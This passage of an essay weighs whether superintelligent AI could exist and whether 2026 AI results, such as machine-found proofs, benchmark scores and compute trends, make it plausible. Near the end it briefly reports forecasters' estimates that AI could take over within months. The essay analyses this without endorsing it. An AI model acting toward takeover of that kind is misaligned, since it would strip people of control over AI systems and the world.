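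Another of Majumdar's theorems is more helpful to defenders of superintelligence than he suggests. Across every possible mix of a fixed list of tasks, a system's lowest average mark is its mark on its worst task. He concludes that there is no AGI independent of the mix. But the theorem also means that a system that does well on every task will do well whatever the mix. Vega's lowest mark was 80, so its average cannot fall below 80, while Maria's can fall to 40 and Orion's to 10. Generality therefore depends much less on the mix for systems that are good at everything on the list than for systems with uneven abilities.

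Majumdar also argues that no computer program could correctly decide, for every system, whether it is an AGI. Examiners can still test one system on a random sample of tasks. If it passed all 1,000 tasks in a sample, they could be about 95 per cent confident that it fails fewer than 3 in 1,000 overall. They would first have to decide which tasks to sample from.

### A finite list of tasks

For practical purposes, researchers can replace "all computable environments" with a smaller set of problems. Legg and Hutter discuss the C-Test, which José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado designed in the 1990s. People or machines taking the test continue sequences of letters. Each question is graded by a version of complexity that also counts a program's running time, which makes it computable. Continuing "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9, and the answer is m. Continuing "a, a, z, c, y, e, x"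 has a complexity of 12, and the answer is g, because two alphabetical sequences alternate, one running backwards. In each question one answer is much simpler than the others, so the choice of reference machine matters less. Legg and Hutter mainly object that the test covers only prediction, while succeeding in the world also takes action.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, note that strictly limiting the score to tasks of human interest would invalidate many of the theorems about AIXI. That would weaken the theory of ideal agents, but a machine doesn't have to be provably optimal to outperform people.

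*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a study of the energy efficiency of intelligent systems, replaces Legg and Hutter's infinite sum with a sum over a finite list of weighted tasks. Each system gets a mark between 0 and 1 on each task. Anyone can calculate this total, and it no longer depends on a reference machine. But somebody has to choose the tasks and the weights, as the two examiners did for Maria, Orion and Vega.

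## Could such a machine exist at all?

Such a machine could very probably exist. Human brains show that matter can be intelligent, and no known law of nature makes the human level a maximum. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, by the mathematician Landgrebe and the philosopher Smith, makes the fullest case against this view, arguing that general AI is mathematically impossible because nobody can model the human brain. The book gives good reasons to doubt that anyone will copy a particular person's brain into a computer, but a machine doesn't have to copy a brain to outperform one.

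### The argument from brains

Chalmers argues from the brain in two ways. One argument goes like this:

1. The brain is a machine, meaning that it consists of parts that obey laws and affect one another in lawful ways.
2. People will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves.
3. A machine that behaves roughly as a person does has human-level intelligence.
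4. Therefore, unless something stops us, there will be human-level AI.

The other argument starts from evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. Engineers can plan, so they should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Chalmers admits that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. We can't infer how lucky it was from its success on Earth, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where it succeeded. But its success does show that a mind can arise without anyone understanding how minds work.

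Someone can reject both arguments by holding that the mind is partly non-physical and that this part affects what we do. Chalmers sees little evidence for this. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. If he is right, a laptop could never think as we do, but engineers might still build a device that uses the same processes.

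Neither argument shows that a machine could be more intelligent than a human. A more accurate emulation of Maria's brain would be more like Maria, not cleverer than her. To expect more, we also have to believe that human intelligence isn't the highest possible. Chalmers finds it implausible that it is. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on food, and evolution shaped it for survival, not for proving theorems. It would be a strange coincidence if those constraints had produced the best possible mind, and computers already outperform people at chess and arithmetic.

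### What digital systems can do that brains can't

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems, all of which grow with computing power. Three are differences of degree from what people can do: computers take in and put out information faster, process it faster, and hold far more of it in memory. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, reports his estimate that electronic components could run about ten million times faster than neurons and pass signals about two million times faster. An electronic mind wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster, because its speed also depends on how many steps each thought takes.

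The other three look more like differences of kind. Unlike a person, who has only one brain, a program can move to a better computer. Anyone with access to a program can also copy it exactly, including everything it has learned. Training another surgeon takes years, but a hospital with an excellent robot surgeon could copy its software in an afternoon. Identical copies can also share what they learn by directly averaging the changes that learning makes to each of them, whereas people have to put their experience into words and lose much of it.

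Copying would help a system match the tens of thousands of experts in the Google DeepMind standard. A company with a system equal to one expert could run 30,000 copies of it. But the copies would share the same blind spots, so they might do worse than 30,000 different people.

Brains have advantages too. Genewein and colleagues note that analogue computation could in principle use less energy. They also discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep models of the world because they can communicate so little. A machine that exchanges data freely might never need such models. Training on human writing seems to give machines some of our abstractions, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

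### The argument that nobody can model a mind

All of this assumes that a computer can be generally intelligent, which Landgrebe and Smith deny. They distinguish "logic systems", whose behaviour equations can capture, from complex systems such as living bodies. In a complex system, the parts, the ways they interact and the range of possible states all keep changing. Landgrebe and Smith argue that mathematics can describe such systems only partially, that the brain is one of them, and that computers can only run mathematical models, so more computing power would not help.

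The formal core of the argument in Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Rolling a die is ergodic because one person who rolls 6,000 times will get about the same average as 6,000 people who roll once each.

Their example of a process that isn't ergodic is a gamble, which they take from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round, the player tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's money by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. Averaged over many players, the money grows by 5 per cent a round:

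(0.5 × 1.5) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 1.05

But anyone who keeps playing will get about as many tails as heads, and one of each multiplies the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a loss of 10 per cent over two rounds, or about 5 per cent a round. If many players start with $100 and play 100 rounds, they will end up with an average of about $13,150, but the typical player will have 52 cents. Only about one in seven will be ahead, and a few enormous wins account for the high average.

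AI models learn by reducing their average error on a set of examples. Statistical theory guarantees similar results on new examples only if they come from the same source as the training examples, with the same probabilities. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings never meet this condition, because they aren't ergodic. No training set could represent them adequately, so success in training gives "no guarantee as to future performance".

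The gamble doesn't support this step. The coin's odds never change, so a program could learn them from a few thousand tosses and rely on them from then on. We can also calculate exactly what will happen to the players. Collins, in *Ergodicity economics*, uses logarithms to analyse one round of the same bet. A gambler with $100 who values money by its logarithm will refuse to play, because the bet is worth 4.55 on that scale and keeping the $100 is worth 4.61. On the same scale, one player's average change per round over time equals the average change across many players, so the changes are ergodic even though the amount of money isn't.

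Landgrebe and Smith accept that their example is much simpler than real complex systems. But then a lack of ergodicity can't by itself make those systems impossible to model. They need a different premise, that the world keeps producing situations unlike those in the training data.

That premise is true, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't imply failure. A doctor who trained before 2020 had never seen Covid-19, and no theorem guaranteed that her training would help. Much of it did, because she already knew how to treat patients struggling to breathe. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a similar point about self-driving cars. Landgrebe and Smith want the reliability that a mathematical proof provides, but Rapaport thinks the cars only need to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

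Landgrebe and Smith also say that the human brain can respond well to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. So at least one physical system copes with a changing world. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, doubts that people cope as well as this suggests. People can't tell whether it will be raining on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that a machine could emulate the mind only partially, as a weather forecast emulates the weather. But a partial emulation can still be useful, since a forecast predicts the weather much better than looking at the sky does.

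### Simulating a brain

An obvious reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that brains are physical and computers can simulate physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed what is now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If he was right, such a computer could simulate a brain.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They add that simulating a brain would require the equations that govern it and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could measure. Even a perfect simulation, they say, would show only one way events could unfold, so it couldn't forecast what will happen in an open environment.

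The point about measurement is good and makes an exact copy of a living person's brain look hopeless. But it concerns what people can find out, and Landgrebe and Smith say they don't claim the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if we knew the equations and starting state. They ask too much of a simulation in their point about forecasting, since a simulated Maria wouldn't have to forecast the world any better than Maria does.

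Skeptics have a better answer to people who cite the universal approximation theorem, according to which a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function within a bounded range. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it.

### Does a machine need to copy a brain?

Rapaport argues that people vary in intelligence, and that a machine only has to get within the human range, by whatever method works. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we still don't understand feathers, but we can fly.

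Simon compares brains to hurricanes. Forecasters can't say days ahead which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, a program might be as intelligent as a particular person without being able to predict what that person will decide tomorrow. He adds that 1980s drum machines couldn't reproduce every nuance of a human drummer, but people still made music with them.

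Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligent behaviour needs the entire brain, because drugs and diseases that disturb only part of it already do harm. That harm shows that a brain can't easily spare its parts, but it doesn't show that every intelligent system needs the same parts. Similarly, a car won't get far on three wheels, even though a motorcycle needs only two.

Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* that machine learning had worked for translation but couldn't be extended to human dialogue. Chatbots now hold conversations on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that they meant dialogue "in its full generality", and they still regard language models as only partial models. But partial models can do far more than the 2019 argument suggested, and Landgrebe and Smith now describe them as very effective in software engineering if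 people review the output carefully.

Rapaport mainly objects that Landgrebe and Smith never prove that anything is impossible. Turing did, by showing that a general method for identifying programs that never finish would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith instead review the existing kinds of mathematics and conclude that none of them can capture a complex system. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that no revolution in mathematics will change this. Rapaport replies that physicists before Newton might have said the same about physics. He also complains that Landgrebe and Smith define complex systems almost as systems that nobody can model.

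Evolution is the best counterexample, since it produced the first brain without a mathematical model. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that nobody can repeat what evolution did, but engineers who train a neural network don't write down equations for thinking either. They choose the data and a method for adjusting the network, then have to study the trained network to find out how it works.

Their argument is therefore a reason to expect machines to make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't prove that machines can't be generally intelligent. In the 2026 paper, they attack the benchmarks that AI companies use, though they concede that bad benchmarks wouldn't prove their case. They also say that machines will never have a will or consciousness, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires neither.

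### Better equipment or a new kind of thought?

Someone could accept that machines might outperform us and still object to the word "superintelligence". On this view, such a machine would think much as we do, but with more speed, more memory and more copies of itself. It would differ from us only in degree, as a crane differs from a person in how much it can lift.

How well this objection works depends on which of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence we mean: speed, collective or quality. *Superintelligence 5* explains that a collective superintelligence is especially good at work its members can divide up, while a quality superintelligence can do mental work that people in practice can't, just as people can do things other animals can't.

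The objection applies best to speed. Chalmers stipulates that making a mind faster, with no other change, doesn't make it more intelligent. Speed would still be very useful, but it wouldn't help a mind solve a problem it could never understand, as Vinge pointed out with his example of the dog.

More minds help with some tasks more than others. The reading-group guide suggests that ten people looking for the same fact online would find it only a bit sooner than one person, while someone who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time. In the discussion under the guide, one reader estimated that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation. Another, who had worked on graphene, thought the easy discoveries had run out. The first graphene experiments were simple and won a Nobel Prize,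 but each of his own experiments was much harder than the last. A well-organised collective of machines could do far better than human science if poor organisation is the problem, but it would face the same difficulty as human scientists if discoveries simply get harder.

The objection is most interesting when it concerns quality, meaning whether a machine could have a thought that no person could ever follow. In one sense it couldn't, because a patient clerk with enough paper and time could carry out any ordinary computer program by hand. But at one step a second, the clerk would need about 32 years to do what a processor running a billion steps a second does in one second, and might finish without understanding what the program was for. If "better equipment" covers every difference between that clerk and a computer, it covers everything that any ordinary computer could ever do, and we can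 learn nothing from the objection about how capable machines could become.

Bostrom's definition depends on how well a system performs, not on whether it thinks in a new way. People may think in a fundamentally different way from chimpanzees, or they may just have better equipment, but in either case people decide what happens to the forests where chimpanzees live. Bostrom also thinks that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so a machine that was merely fast might design one with better ideas.

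### What no machine could do

Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Some of its limits come from physics. No signal travels faster than light, so a machine on Earth couldn't steer a rover on Mars from moment to moment, because its commands would take at least three minutes to arrive. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a region of a given size and energy can hold only a limited amount of information. Building things takes time and materials. Testing whether a drug adds ten years to people's lives takes more than ten years, unless someone can simulate human bodies precisely enough to replace the trial.

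Computational complexity sets another limit. Suppose the only way to solve a puzzle is to try every setting of a row of switches. Each extra switch doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more switches in the same time. As far as anyone knows, the work needed to solve many practical problems grows roughly this fast in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate solutions often work well with much less computation.

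A superintelligence would also need data. If no trace survives of what Julius Caesar ate on the morning he crossed the Rubicon, no amount of intelligence could recover it. Imprecise measurements limit predictions too. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Landgrebe and Smith are right that complex systems are hard to predict, and this would be true for a superintelligence too.

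The all-knowing computer in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* would break some of these limits. Bostrom's superintelligence wouldn't have to, because it only needs to do much better than people, who face the same limits. As Simon says, even if there is a ceiling on how well any computer can cope with the world, that ceiling may be well above human ability.

However, Genewein and colleagues say that we can't easily use general limits to predict whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate to its pre-industrial state.

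## Do the abilities of AI systems in 2026 make superintelligence plausible?

The abilities of AI systems in 2026 make superintelligence plausible, though they don't show that anyone is about to build it. AI has solved mathematical problems that researchers across whole fields had failed to solve for decades. But Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains, and there is much less evidence of comparable ability in fields where a computer can't check the answer.

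### Open problems that AI has solved

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points, spaced one unit apart, has 180 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model proved that in some arrangements it grows faster than he conjectured. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

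On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, less than four hours apart. The problem concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with top row *a*, *b* and bottom row *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables need more products, but the two calculations still differ only in their plus and minus signs. For a table with 20 rows, each calculation written out in full has about 2.4 billion billion products, but a shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

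For more than forty years, the best result was only that the number of steps must grow slightly faster than the square of the number of rows, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news article. The new proofs show that it eventually outgrows every fixed power of the number of rows, even the hundredth. Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 张 (2026) quotes Tom Gur of Cambridge, who said the work went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had. Varun Kanade of Oxford added that P versus NP, the more famous problem of whether every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quick to solve, still needs new methods.

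Three days earlier Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, the standard estimate gives about 78,628 primes below a million, but there are 78,498. The hypothesis limits how fast such errors can grow as we count further.

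Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for full confidence in it:

1. Experts had carefully vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
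4. Several checking programs, by different programmers, accepted the proof.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports another check of all 175,187 files, also without errors.

We know that the Riemann Hypothesis is true, but hardly anyone understands why. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. Rubinstein's draft of a readable version is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, so the proof shows what an expert and an AI can do together. OpenAI's 377 results from October are better evidence of what AI can do with little help, because most came from a single prompt.

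On 2 December Anthropic published a much shorter proof, five pages long, that settles the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace of the rotation. The problem asks whether every transformation of a certain kind, in a space with infinitely many dimensions, has an invariant subspace other than the whole space and its central point. An internal model found a transformation that has none. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers.

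AI has also found a flaw in a system intended for real use. HAWK, a method of signing digital documents, was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so a drop from 128 bits to 64, for instance, would cut that work by a factor of about 18 billion billion. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The model took 60 hours and used about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

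Several of these results are good evidence that AI can meet the Google DeepMind standard on particular problems in mathematics. They don't show that it can do so reliably, or in most other fields.

### Have the models already seen the answers?

Sceptics have good reasons to distrust many test scores. AI models learn from internet text, which may include questions and answers from the tests researchers later give them. Researchers call this contamination, and Landgrebe and Smith use it to argue that rising scores don't show rising intelligence.

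Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. The best systems scored about 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the test. Its staff had examined 138 tasks that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

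Some of the flawed tasks rejected correct solutions, which makes models look less capable than they are. OpenAI examined only tasks that a model kept failing, so the share of flawed tasks in the whole test is probably lower than 59.4 per cent. Memorised solutions are the bigger problem for anyone who cites high scores, because they inflate those scores.

A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, uses software that isn't publicly available. Leading models scored about 23 per cent when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70 per cent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the new tasks were also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the difference. They also mention that when researchers hid one of the wrong answers in a multiple-choice question, some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the question. A review of 55 studies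 found no method that reliably detects contamination in all its forms.

None of this can explain the new proofs. A model couldn't have memorised a proof of VP ≠ VNP, for example, because no one had one. Landgrebe and Smith also complain that AI models favour long answers and irrelevant citations when they mark other models' answers. This doesn't affect Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

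The models did learn from published mathematics. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. But mathematicians also build on published work, and none of them had used it to prove the hypothesis in all that time.

A better objection is that companies announce their successes and seldom say how many problems their models failed to solve. The proofs show that AI can sometimes solve very hard problems, but not how often. A test with a fixed list of questions measures this better, because everyone can see what fraction a model got wrong.

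FrontierMath is a test of this kind, made up of very difficult mathematical problems with known answers. AI systems scored 40 per cent on it at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Contamination is possible in principle because the answers exist, but the same generation of systems later solved problems that had no known answers, so contamination is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement.

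### Uneven abilities and slow effects

AI's abilities are uneven even within mathematics. In the same month that AI went far beyond existing techniques on VP ≠ VNP, it took a twenty-year-old technique for elliptic curves only a little further. An elliptic curve is a kind of equation, and its rank measures how rich it is in solutions that are whole numbers or fractions. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Whether ranks can grow without limit is still an open question.

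The gap between ability and results is wider in software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent. At those rates, each release involves more than twice as much coding as before:

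2.8 / 1.3 ≈ 2.15

Downloads didn't rise to match either. Presumably people still have to decide what to build, test it and agree to release it, so faster coding leaves more work waiting at those stages.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing a method from turning it into products and from getting people to adopt them. They argue that adoption takes decades, as it did with electricity, because organisations have to change how they work. In this outlook, as Genewein and colleagues describe it, AI has profound effects, but no greater than those of the internet or the smartphone, and societies have time to adapt.

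This is a strong argument against expecting sudden economic change, but a weaker one against superintelligence. Bostrom's definition is about what a machine can do, not how many companies use it. A hospital might take ten years to approve a machine that was better than all its doctors from the start. The software study is still relevant to ability. If current AI were better than people at every stage of making software, and companies let it do every stage, we would expect releases to have risen about as much as coding did. Either AI is worse at the other stages or companies haven't handed them over, and the study's totals don't show which.

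Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about elections because the results depend largely on chance, this is no obstacle to superintelligence, since there is little room for any forecaster to improve. But if people remain better at persuasion because they understand one another in ways that machines don't, machines would lack an ability that matters in politics, business and war.

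### Would more computing power be enough?

In his September 2026 essay, Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can't get to superintelligence just by making language models bigger, because many technical breakthroughs are still missing.

People who disagree often point to the growth of effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate it from three trends of the past decade:

- Hardware improves, so a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year.
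- Companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware each year.
- Algorithms improve, so the same computing power goes about 3 times as far each year.

Multiplying these gives the yearly growth:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this total down to ten. As an example of better algorithms, the computing power needed to train a system as good as AlexNet, a 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, has fallen each year to about a third of the previous year's level. The estimate is uncertain because an error in any of the three numbers carries over to the result. Some research puts the gain from algorithms at 6 times a year for recent models, which would double the total to 22.5.

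If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would be a thousand times larger in three years and ten billion times larger in ten. It probably can't grow that fast for ten years, because companies would run out of money. If they spent $500 billion on AI hardware this year and multiplied their spending by 2.5 each year, they would spend about $49 trillion in the fifth year from now, more than a third of what the world now produces in a year.

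If spending stopped growing but the other two trends continued, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year, or about 1,800-fold over five years instead of 180,000-fold. Growth might be even slower, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments on new hardware.

Even so, today's abilities would soon become cheap. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if costs fall by three-quarters each year, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Thousands of people could then afford to attempt famous problems that only a few companies can afford to attempt now. But lower costs wouldn't create new abilities, except where a very large number of copies of an AI system can do something together that one copy can't.

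The main uncertainty is how much more capable AI will become with more computing power. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold annual growth in effective compute will produce one step a year. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, progress will be explosive. Genewein and colleagues consider both possible, as well as anything in between. They also think AI might reach the limits of current methods by the end of the decade. Developers could run out of good training data, for example, although models may be able to generate more by practising in simulations.

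Newport could therefore accept every number in the calculation and still be right, because effective compute measures the inputs to AI systems, not their abilities. But he doesn't say in the essay which breakthroughs are missing, or name a task that a larger language model will never be able to do. Ten weeks after he published it, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Claude had an expert's help and mathematics is only one domain, so the proof doesn't refute Newport, but it should make anyone less confident about what language models can't do.

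He also points out that AI is more than language models, which have very little to do with the programs that win at board games, predict the shapes of proteins and drive cars. This is true, but it supports the other side as much as his own, because developers could combine language models with other kinds of AI if language models turn out to be insufficient.

### Forecasts and surveys

Most forecasts of recent AI progress were too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the events of the previous eighteen months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The comparison includes forecasts by Todd himself, who had argued in March 2025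 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks, by the time a person needs, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
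| Share of work tasks that people do with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

The biggest mistake was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences predicted when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, so the median was about 28 years too late. Todd himself had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

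These mistakes partly have a common cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anyone who didn't foresee this faster progress would have made forecasts that were too slow on several questions at once. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. His table of misses is good evidence that forecasters were surprised, but it doesn't show that they always underestimate AI.

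Some forecasts have overestimated the speed of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes a rapid rise to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's forecasters, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent.

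In November 2026 several forecasters brought their dates forward after a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) points out that the figure, which METR considers highly uncertain, is for well-specified tasks. On the main index of test scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models, but 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers' models. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help competitors.

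The *AI 2027* forecasters reacted within a week. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo had already moved his date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now all expect AI that could replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Such AI would come close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

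Their own model had not predicted what METR reported. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version put the chance of AI speeding up progress as much as they now infer at under 4 per cent. They looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion. It was reasonable of them to change their minds, but if one report can move a forecast by more than a year, we shouldn't rely heavily on the new date either.

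*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists others who changed their forecasts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should be shorter but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He also thinks people should have changed their minds months earlier, since the companies had been describing their faster progress all along.

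These forecasters don't represent AI researchers in general. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Only 27 per cent agreed that existing methods could produce AGI, defined in the survey as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. 42 per cent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. AI safety researchers were much more likely than the rest to think that existing methods would be enough.

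Only about 10 per cent of the people Field contacted replied, so the sample may be unrepresentative. The survey also predates all the results of 2026, and some of those who doubted existing methods may have changed their minds since, as Todd did about mathematics. It is useful mainly as a reminder that the people who write most about superintelligence are more confident about it than many of their colleagues were.

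### The step that remains an extrapolation

The biggest leap is from problems with checkable answers to other problems. In mathematics, a system can try a thousand approaches, and a proof checker will pick out the one that works even if the other 999 fail. Developers can also use the checker to train the next system. Cryptography and much of programming are similar, since it's possible to check whether an attack works or a program passes its tests.

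Most other work isn't like this. A government negotiating a peace treaty gets one attempt and may not know for years whether it succeeded. A surgeon has to succeed with nearly every patient, whereas a mathematician who solves one famous problem in a hundred is still exceptional. A superintelligent machine would have to be good at work where mistakes do serious harm and nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. METR's estimate doesn't cover such work because it applies to well-specified tasks.

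There are some reasons to think that AI will gain the abilities it still lacks. Developers have so far improved many abilities together, and a system that can find a new idea in number theory may be able to find one in medicine. Many forecasters also expect AI systems to improve themselves until they have the remaining abilities. Landgrebe and Smith, however, argue that machines will fail when the world changes in ways their training didn't cover. The new proofs only partly answer this objection. An unsolved problem is unfamiliar, but the rules of mathematics never change, while a new law or competitor can make a business's plans useless.

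Forecasts also assume that progress will continue at roughly its present rate. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people disagree about this mainly because they have different views of how technology develops, rather than of the technical facts. One of their examples is the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 generalized from the repeated doubling of coal production to a law of acceleration, which he later applied to human thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

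The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a more careful argument. He accepts that every technology eventually levels off, but thinks a new one always takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Reasoning models fit this pattern, because they sped up progress again. But one example doesn't show that another breakthrough will arrive when reasoning models level off.

Fisher and Severini are right that we can't learn from a graph when its trend will end. But technical facts matter more than they suggest, since so many forecasts changed in November because of evidence about AI systems, not a new theory of history. Evidence from other fields could change them again. If an AI system ran companies better than the best managers for several years, or consistently planned better vaccination campaigns than the best public health teams, we would learn more about superintelligence than we would from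 another theorem.

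## Could AI improve itself into superintelligence?

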